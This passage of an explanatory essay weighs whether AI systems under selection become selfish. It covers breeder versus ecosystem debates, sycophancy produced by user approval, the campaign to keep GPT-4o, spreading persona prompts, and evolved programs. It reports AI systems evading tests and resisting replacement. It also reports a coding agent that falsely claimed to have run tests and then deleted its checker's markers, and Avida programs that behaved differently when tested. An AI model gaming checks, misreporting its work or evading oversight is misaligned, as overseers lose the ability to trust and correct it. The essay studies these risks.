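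Controlling resisters is harder if some are better than others at escaping and pass this ability on to their copies. Suppose breeders keep the number of ordinary resisters constant, but a new kind appears that they catch only 5 per cent of the time. Each system of the new kind leaves an average of 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14 copies per generation, while every other system leaves 1.0. If the new kind starts as one system in a thousand, it makes up half the population after about 53 generations. At Lo and Zhao's estimate of an AI generation's length, this would take 13 to 53 years, so breeders would have time to notice and improve their checks. Software that copied itself every day would make up half the population in less than two months.

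The new kind has an advantage over ordinary resisters because the checks are imperfect, and over compliant systems because customers still put off replacing it. If a new rule made switching easy and *s* fell to zero, the new kind would leave only 0.95 copies and slowly die out. Breeders can therefore fight resistance by removing the reward for it as well as by catching more of it.

### The warning about evolvable AI

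The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026) that the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think it may soon emerge from current trends. They say it could even bring about a new major transition, a change on the scale of the origin of multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

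Müller and his co-authors distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. The distinction is nearly the same as that between domesticated and feral. Developers who vary a prompt and keep the version with the best score are breeders. Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, was an ecosystem scenario. The paper describes some current methods as "edging closer" to ecosystem scenarios, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people wrote the coding tests that largely determine which versions of the agent reproduce.

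The paper treats the ability to evolve greater complexity as a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. As the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium (KVAB, 2026) points out in its summary, organisms don't need intelligence to harm or manipulate others. The rabies virus, for example, spreads because infected animals become more likely to bite. AI could also evolve faster than organisms do. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, AI systems could inherit traits that their predecessors acquired during use, and could improve by design without waiting for beneficial mutations.

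The paper's main objection to comparing AI systems with livestock is that people select them for different traits. Farmers choose animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which have little effect on how easy the animals are to control. People can control animals because they have greater cognitive capacity, but developers select AI systems for that same capacity, which would gradually close the gap between AI systems and people.

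Boudry answers that developers have spent decades selecting chess programs for playing strength. The programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of uncontrolled selection.

The chess example supports Boudry's claim that ability doesn't bring a desire for dominance. But a chess program applies its skill only to chess, whereas a system that can write software and predict what testers will look for could use the same skills to evade those testers. Selection for cognitive capacity might therefore lower the proportion of resisters that breeders catch, even if it creates no new ones. In the worked example, lowering that proportion from one in six to one in twenty was enough to make resistance spread.

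### Judging systems from the outside

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called the paper's assessment of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry*, published alongside it in the journal, that breeding can go wrong even while people stay in control, because breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. Such testing can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

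If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without failing, and the tests resemble real use, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 3,300 uses. A system used a million times a day could therefore still fail about 300 times a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, his response to the reply, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk. But he points out that for thousands of years breeders chose the dogs they liked without knowing anything about genes or embryos. This history shows that breeders can make animals docile by selecting on behaviour alone, but not that they can rule out rare failures. If one dog in ten thousand turns on its owner, it injures a few people, whereas a flaw in a language model's weights could make many copies fail at once.

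### Many breeders with different aims

Boudry and Friederich's argument assumes centralized control over copying, according to the 2026 paper. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then copy and modify them cheaply. Users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread, and Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry replies that breeding has seldom had a central authority. Thousands of people produced the crops and dogs of medieval Europe, often without meaning to change them. He argues that when many people select with different aims, AI systems are less likely to all converge on one selfish type, just as dog breeds diverged.

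Boudry is right that many breeders are still breeders, but they are harder to stop when something goes wrong. After a series of fatal attacks, the British government banned the breeding and sale of American Bully XL dogs in England and Wales from the end of 2023, and required people who kept theirs to have them neutered. No authority can do the equivalent for a file of model weights that people have saved on thousands of private computers. Decentralized copying can therefore count as domestication under Boudry's test even if no one is able to stop it.

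A second objection concerns selection after release. Even if companies select for docility, platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters, and attackers may favour versions good at breaking into computers. The paper warns that this can bring "selfish" traits back. Boudry accepts that such selection could do harm, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. But he attributes the harm to what people want, and he objects to calling the systems selfish. The paper asks "who was controlling whom" when people bred sugar beet for more sugar. Boudry answers, as he does for the cocker spaniel, that people did the choosing.

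His answer works better for sugar beet than for systems that get past filters. Spammers who keep whichever version gets through only want to make sales, so they count as breeders. But the trait they select is the ability to escape other people's control. If one of their systems began to copy itself without them, that trait would already make it hard to remove.

### Deception and the charge of circularity

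An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might also interfere with breeding by hiding its selfishness until the selection was over. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system with this understanding would try. But they point out that the system would have to be selfish already, so it would be circular to use its deception to explain how selection made AI selfish. They argue that a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness and deception to build up over many generations without developers managing to select against them, and they had seen no compelling reason to expect this.

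The charge succeeds against an argument that starts with a scheming machine, but not against the worked example, where the hard-to-catch resisters don't need to want to hide. A system might resist replacement only in situations that the tests don't cover. Breeders would then remove related systems that resist more obviously and keep this one, and its copies would also behave differently in tested and untested situations. The example still assumes that resistance gives a system an advantage, which anyone who predicts this outcome has to show.

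In the 2026 paper, Müller and his co-authors say that language models already show skill at deception, and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour can survive ordinary safety training. Boudry replies that models produce deceptive text because they continue stories as people would. He adds that deception seems to lower a model's fitness, since developers who find it retrain the model. This is true of the deception they find, but retraining on known cases does not remove undetected cases, which selection would favour.

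In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry compares a language model with a moth whose wing markings fool predators. The moth doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but the genes for the markings spread because the deception helps moths survive. He sees no such feedback for a language model already in use, because its propagation doesn't depend on fooling anyone. That seems right for a single conversation, but developers choose between versions of a model partly by test scores and users' ratings, so a version that fools testers or users could leave more descendants. Harris's model of self-designing programs has the same feedback.

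Müller and colleagues think it matters little whether deception comes from evolution or training. Either way, deception gives a system leverage over people, which could help the system gain the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. The charge of circularity doesn't affect this argument, because the argument treats deception as a route to uncontrolled selection rather than a product of it.

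### If AI systems go feral

Both sides agree that uncontrolled selection among AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich would expect many generations of such selection to produce systems that strive for dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks that some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or through malice. Müller and his co-authors, unlike Hendrycks, do not claim that AI systems already evolve in this way. The two sides disagree about how close uncontrolled selection is and how bad it would be.

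Müller and colleagues cite two kinds of experiments as evidence that selection without breeders may be close. In some, AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. In others, they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorized copies. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution. Copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions, and the copies would have to survive long enough for any differences between them to matter.

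Their original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had adapted over hundreds of millions of years to spread between animals, whereas people have controlled the reproduction of AI systems from the start. The reply explains that the comparison was about prevention, since people knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans from animals and could have made them safer with stricter rules. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and notes that many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza. On either reading, the comparison doesn't help to estimate how soon AI systems might evolve without control.

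The paper's comparison with antibiotics is more useful. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. The paper argues that imperfect attempts to control evolving AI will likewise select for the ability to evade them. Boudry accepts this and expects that feral systems would be very hard to eliminate.

Imperfect control can still work, however. Smallpox vaccination never reached everyone, yet the disease disappeared without a vaccine-resistant strain taking over. Resistance also depends on how strong the selection pressure is. Farmers have found that pests often become resistant more slowly when chemicals are used to contain them rather than wipe them out, but *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* identifies medical situations in which containment would fail sooner than standard treatment. The risk of resistance should therefore affect how people try to control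 feral AI, but it is no reason to leave such AI alone.

Boudry expects a long arms race rather than the end of the world. Defenders have kept computer viruses in check for decades, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But defenders have little experience of software that evolves by itself. Most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation, as Boudry and Friederich note elsewhere, and human programmers have done most of the adapting. Parasites also sometimes destroy their hosts. The chytrid fungus, which can infect many amphibian species, has wiped out dozens of them.

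Boudry and Friederich suggest that feral AI, meaning intelligent systems free of human control, could plan its own successors instead of evolving blindly, in effect becoming its own breeder. Whether that would be better for people depends on the systems' goals. The systems would also start with whatever traits people had bred into them. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them.

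### Keeping reproduction under human control

Müller and colleagues want regulation now, and they appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Because experts' estimates include the collapse of human society, Müller and colleagues would plan for the worst outcome in that range. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for keeping countries on fossil fuels when they could have used nuclear power, and for suspensions of a COVID-19 vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He is more open to a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks. The disagreement matters little for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both sides support, because the ban would give up few of AI's benefits.

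The trio's main proposal goes further and would keep the reproduction of AI systems under central human control that is "absolute and complete", as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research puts it. In 2021, *Robot Evolution* made a similar proposal for physical robots, which would reproduce only in special centres. Staff there could limit the robots' numbers, test each new one before release, and use a "kill switch" to stop reproduction. Such control is easier to enforce for robots, which need printers and assembly equipment to reproduce, than for software, which needs only a suitable computer.

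Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, support the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think regulators can't apply it without measurable criteria. They propose checking a system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person's help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting, further training or merging with another model.
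- Some versions do better than others, whether on tests, in a market or at avoiding removal.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record each version's ancestry, and forbid agents to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. The arithmetic agents that Pilgrim and colleagues bred had the three middle properties. They lacked the first and the last because the researchers' program made every copy and the agents could only submit an answer.

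## What markets and users select for

Rules about who may copy AI systems don't determine which systems people will want to copy. Companies now mostly decide this based on what customers pay for and how users respond. Hendrycks expects competition for customers and users to erode safety measures and favour selfish systems. Whether it does depends on what buyers reward, and the effect of competition on safety has varied by industry.

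### Competition and safety in other industries

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition helped make flying safer, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt it. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy compared with other sources, even counting its accidents, although critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

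*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes cases in which companies compromised safety to compete or cut costs. Under pressure from imported cars, Ford developed the Pinto in only 25 months and put the petrol tank near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision. Boeing, competing with Airbus, added flight-control software to a new airliner with too little testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. In 1984, toxic gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, after the company running the plant cut spending on maintenance and staff training.

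According to Boudry and Friederich, competition need not erode safety if customers want safety, regulators insist on it, or the law makes companies pay for harm. Ford's customers presumably wanted safe cars too, but few of them could have spotted the fault when buying one. Most of the victims in Bhopal were not the company's customers, so they could not put pressure on it by refusing to buy its products. Electricity customers can't judge a reactor's safety either, which suggests that regulators were mainly responsible for making nuclear power safe. Regulators acted late in Boeing's case, but they then grounded the aircraft, for twenty months in the United States. Competition seems to favour safety when a customer, regulator or court can both recognise a danger and penalise the producer for it.

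Boudry and Friederich accept that this is harder with AI, because a general-purpose model can fail in far more ways than a reactor and engineers understand its workings less well. They still see no reason to expect selfishness, because AI's many uses create different selection pressures. Another difficulty is that some harmful traits, unlike plane crashes, may please customers. People like to hear that they are right, for example. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "survival of the most addictive" on social media, where platforms keep whatever holds people's attention and drop the rest.

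### How approval produces flattery

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people compared answers from language models. Many pairs were equally agreeable. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people preferred it about 59 per cent of the time in two datasets and 52 per cent in the third.

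Even a slight preference like this can have a large effect in training. Developers often use such judgements to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. A common method chooses the scores so that the odds of people preferring answer A to answer B are

e^(score of A − score of B)

Odds of 59 to 41 correspond to a score difference of ln(59/41), or about 0.36. If the reward model learns only this general tendency, it always scores the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers about 0.36 higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards agreeing every time, rather than 59 per cent of the time.

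A reward model could also learn to favour agreement mainly when users are right, since much of the preference for agreement came from such cases. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in a collection of votes from the public, but a 2-point disadvantage in a collection from five countries designed to study diverse values. The pressure towards flattery therefore depends on who judges the answers and what they are judging. Replacing people with automated judges doesn't necessarily remove it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges that emphasised values such as supportiveness, which they had picked as likely to increase inappropriate agreement. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with judges that played those values down.

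In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

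Users' approval influenced this update twice, first as a reward in training and then in the decision to release it. Like the breeders of the Lenape potato, the developers got a trait they had not wanted. They could remove it quickly because it was easy to notice and they controlled every copy. A smaller increase in flattery might have lasted much longer.

### How much flattery users want

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured flattery in current models and tested whether users want more of it. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest or share money, some of them after consulting a chatbot. Each participant first said which way they were leaning, and the chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for that choice than against it. The researchers then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about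 as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were no worse than older ones.

When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Earlier studies had found that people rated sycophantic answers more highly and were more willing to reuse the systems that gave them, which *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes as a "perverse incentive". Both findings could be right if people like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. Biologists call selection for a middle value stabilising selection. Human birth weight was long a standard example, because very small and very large babies were both less likely to survive. If users select for flattery in this way, competition will keep some of it in AI systems but won't keep increasing it.

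Users could still differ widely from the average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The harm may also be smaller than many people expect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although 82 per cent of the experts they surveyed had predicted it would drive them further apart. Participants apparently learned something from the advice despite its slant. But these were short conversations about set problems, and the results may not apply to someone who confides in a chatbot every day.

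### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o had many users of that kind. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, and protests began within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts how one student told the company's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). The protests grew to their highest level yet, but OpenAI went ahead. Some business customers kept limited access until April.

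*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) draws on 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement. Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27 per cent and of dependence on the model for work in about 13 per cent. Many users also objected that the company had taken away their choice. Both samples consist of people who chose to post about the model, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

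Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2023 that charming AI systems would be more likely to "cause outrage at suggestions to destroy them". Adele Lopez, who studied chatbot users' posts on Reddit, went further in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez had at first thought GPT-4o stumbled on "such a successful tactic" by luck, but was no longer sure.

If "tactic" means only that GPT-4o's warmth led people to defend it, the word adds nothing to the observation that users were attached to the model. Giant pandas also attract protection through their appearance, without planning to. If "tactic" means that GPT-4o was warm in order to stay in service, the claim needs further evidence, such as the model working harder to win users' affection in conversations where it had information about its retirement than in others. The campaign's success isn't enough, because a model trained to please people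 could have inspired the same campaign without aiming to survive.

Evolutionary language is more useful here for describing the trait than for describing the model. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust ChatGPT's warmth. The campaign kept GPT-4o's weights in service for about six more months, but its influence on other models lasted longer. A trait that users liked outlasted the model in ChatGPT, so "the model secured its own survival" is a poor description of the outcome.

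### Personas that spread as text

Lopez wrote mainly about personas that chatbots adopted in long conversations. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts and found almost no such cases before January 2025 but a surge in April. Typically, someone using GPT-4o reported that their chatbot had "awakened". Its messages focused on spirals, consciousness and the rights of AI. Many of these users then posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", records from which a particular persona could be recreated. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half of them worked.

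Lopez thought that most of the personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, though some seemed harmless. This is one person's reading of public posts, so it can't establish how common the personas were or how much harm they did. There is much stronger evidence that people were sharing prompts that recreated the personas, because the prompts themselves were public.

The seeds fit the idea of a selfish replicator better than any AI model does. Their wording varies, copying preserves it, and some versions persuade more people to pass them on. A chain letter that promises good luck to anyone who copies it spreads the same way. Boudry and Friederich's objection about the spaniel's ears is weaker here because a seed can help create the belief that makes someone copy it, whereas the spaniel's genes do not give breeders their fondness for floppy ears.

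The unit of selection here is a piece of text rather than the model. When someone takes a persona from ChatGPT to another company's chatbot, they copy the text but not GPT-4o's weights. Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* similarly treats the underlying pattern of information as the parasite and the persona as a symptom. A persona could then be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it spread at its users' expense. Douglas expects patterns that depend on a long relationship with one user to become less harmful than those that only need the user to post something. He also predicted that distinct strains would appear, and wrote that it would be evidence against strong selection if the personas still looked alike in late 2026.

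One reader of Lopez's post objected that this approach leaves out users' beliefs. Christians spread the Bible because they think it is true, and someone who thinks a conscious being needs help has an obvious reason to post its messages. Such beliefs are a good proximate explanation, and nobody could predict which texts will spread without considering them. The evolutionary explanation adds the prediction that pleas for help will be common among the texts that spread, whether or not any chatbot is conscious, because such pleas persuade people to copy them.

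Ideas can also spread between AI agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) used a simple evolutionary procedure to find messages that agents would adopt and pass on. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, such as a love of whales, and a brief warning made agents almost immune. Whatever the idea, the messages tended to acquire similar language about consciousness, persistence and "resonance", much like that of the personas Lopez described. The researchers had selected the messages for how well they spread, so this language is only weak evidence that the agents wanted to persist.

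Flattery, warmth and seed prompts can all spread because people like them or get hooked on them. They can do harm without any motive behind them, so a test for selfish motives would not detect it.

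## What evolution inside computers has produced

Most predictions about evolving AI are based on animals, but researchers have been evolving computer programs for decades. People often predict both that evolution will produce machines more intelligent than humans and that it will make those machines selfish. The researchers' experiments offer a way to test both predictions.

### Butler and the ladder of progress

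Samuel Butler predicted that machines would become superior to people without becoming selfish. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, he suggested that a mechanical kingdom was growing up after the animal kingdom, as animals had followed plants and plants had followed minerals. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat people kindly, because machines would still depend on them, and to have "no jealousy, no avarice". He nevertheless ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

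Darwin's theory describes evolution as a branching tree, whereas Butler's sequence from minerals to machines treats it as a ladder with more intelligent things on the higher rungs. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies in the circumstances, whether that is a larger brain or a simpler body. Tapeworms, for example, have lost their ancestors' gut because they absorb food that their hosts have already digested.

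In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues showed the same effect in a test tube. They mixed the RNA of a virus with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, and shorter strands took less time to copy. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length.

Evolution therefore gives no general reason to expect intelligence. A breeder can reward intelligence directly, however, and engineers now do this with programs.

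### Breeding better programs

Evolutionary search makes changed copies of existing solutions, scores them, and keeps the better ones as parents of the next generation. Engineers have used it since the 1960s. For most of that time the changes were random, and a random change to a program usually breaks it. Language models are trained on a great deal of code, so they can propose changes that make sense. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes language models in this role as "mutation operators" that draw on knowledge of the subject.

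Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that evolves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. AlphaEvolve picks programs from a database, prompts Google's Gemini models to improve them, runs the new versions and stores them with their scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the better-scoring programs then go back to the language model to produce offspring.

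Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in 20 per cent. One improvement was a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice to handle 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49.

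The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the loop to a coding agent's own code. Its name refers to a hypothetical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Each round has four steps:

1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
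2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its code.
4. The search program tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

A run of 80 rounds on one set of tasks took about two weeks. The useful changes included viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

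| System | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Share of bugs fixed in real software (SWE-bench) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Share of exercises solved in several programming languages (Polyglot) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| AlphaEvolve | Multiplications needed for two 4×4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 |

The archive lets the search branch from earlier agents instead of following a single line. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, in which each agent could modify only the one before it. This version did worse because a single bad change made later improvements harder.

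The method assumes that an agent that codes well will also be good at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure is closer to biological fitness, which also depends on descendants.

The evolved tools made a large difference even though the underlying language model's weights stayed fixed. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the original agent, it solved 19.0 per cent of the bug-fixing tasks, but in the evolved agent it solved 59.5 per cent. With o3-mini, the success rate rose only from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. How much evolution improved the agent therefore depended on the intelligence the model had already gained from training.

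The researchers found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, but Sakana AI, a company that took part in the work, reported some cheating in a side experiment. The agents had sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests, so the researchers set the search to reduce this. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' checker used to detect false claims. The search had rewarded a low count of detected false claims, so this is another case of breeders selecting one trait and getting another. A motive is harder to rule out here than with random mutation, because a language model wrote the change and had information about what the score measured.

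### How much recent progress comes from evolution

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. The system found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power. It also sped up one important calculation in Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), of Google Cloud, note in an update to their announcement that AlphaEvolve became generally available to customers in July 2026.

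These savings are valuable for a company of Google's size, but they are small compared with what deliberate research has contributed. People designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and gradient descent trains it. That research also produced evolutionary search with a language model.

Recent work on matrix multiplication offers a rare precise measure of how much evolutionary search contributed to a result. Multiplying two large *n*×*n* matrices takes roughly *n*^ω operations, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the upper limit on ω. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered it from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They first restated the problem so that gradient descent could handle a much larger version, with 7 million adjustable numbers instead of about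 25,000, which gave 60 per cent of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then refined their optimization program, which gave the remaining 40 per cent.

Three months later, in November 2026, OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The drop from 2.371177 to 2.25 is about 750 times the drop that gradient descent and AlphaEvolve had achieved together. Evolutionary search therefore supplied only a tiny part of the year's progress on this problem.

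AI now contributes to AI research in many other ways. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, and if the contributions add up, AI assistance provides about 40 per cent of the current pace.

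The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The central figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

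The 80 per cent figure covers all AI assistance, so it doesn't measure the contribution of evolutionary search. A researcher who asks a model to write code or run an experiment is still doing deliberate research, only faster. The evidence supports a modest version of the first prediction: evolution can improve machine intelligence when people score the right thing, but it has been a minor source of recent progress.

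### Programs that copy themselves

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine have breeders, so they provide little evidence about uncontrolled selection. The ecologist Thomas Ray removed the breeder in Tierra, a system that did not score programs for usefulness. He described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray wrote a single 80-instruction program that copied itself into free memory, and let it multiply. Tierra introduced random errors. When memory filled up, it deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most mistakes.

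Parasites soon appeared. One had only 45 instructions and lacked the part that does the copying, so it ran the copying instructions of a neighbouring program. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so the parasites multiplied until they ran short of hosts. Some hosts then became immune, and others became hyper-parasites. When a parasite tried to use a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite captured its processing time and used it to make more hyper-parasites. Later, some programs could copy themselves only alongside close relatives, and cheats exploited this cooperation.

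Boudry finds these results strikingly similar to biological evolution, but he notes that Tierra was open only in that people did not choose the winners. Its programs stayed confined to a simulated computer. The parasites were selfish in the biologist's sense, because they spread in a way that harmed their hosts, but they did not become intelligent. In some runs the programs shrank, much like Spiegelman's RNA, and one with just 22 instructions copied itself more than five times as fast as the original.

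A program of 45 instructions is too short to contain a motive. It has no representation of itself or its host, and it runs the same steps whatever the result. An observer can predict what it will do at least as well by reading its instructions as by supposing that it wants to steal processing time.

A similar system called Avida produced behavior that looks more like cunning. Its programs also copy themselves, and can earn extra processing time by doing simple logic tasks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many other researchers, describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators. Ofria wanted to study mutations that did not speed up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system ran the mutant alone in a test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while,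 then began to rise again.

Ofria discovered that his test always gave the programs the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them, so they passed the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. Programs then evolved to do the rewarded tasks only some of the time. One that did them half the time had an even chance of passing and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by measuring copying rates in the main population and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

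This experiment is relevant to Boudry and Friederich's charge that it is circular to explain selfish AI by its ability to deceive breeders. The Avida programs had no selfish aim to hide, and at first they behaved the same in the test as elsewhere. Selection made them deceptive while a breeder was trying to remove the trait. Deception evolved because copying faster was a large advantage and the test had a gap. An AI developer's tests also have gaps, but the experiment can't show whether resisting people would give an AI system a comparable advantage.

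Tierra and Avida each started with a hand-written program that copied itself. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google showed, in *Computational Life*, that self-copying programs can also arise from random code. They started with about 131,000 strings of 64 random bytes. In each round, they joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, and separated the two strings again. Almost nothing happened at first, but in 40 per cent of runs, a program that copied itself over its partner took over within 16,000 rounds.

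Self-copying programs appeared even though nobody had rewarded copying, and even when the researchers turned off random mutation. They appeared in only some of the programming languages the team tried. The simulated world also let any string overwrite another, which ordinary computers try to prevent. The result shows that selfish behaviour can begin without a selfish ancestor or anyone selecting for it, but not that it is likely to begin on the internet.

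In these experiments, uncontrolled selection reliably produced programs that spread at the expense of others. It also produced some cooperation among relatives, consistent with Hamilton's rule. The programs were far too simple to have a selfish motive or a survival drive. The second prediction therefore holds for selfish behaviour in these worlds but remains untested for motives.

### Agents that lose their safety training

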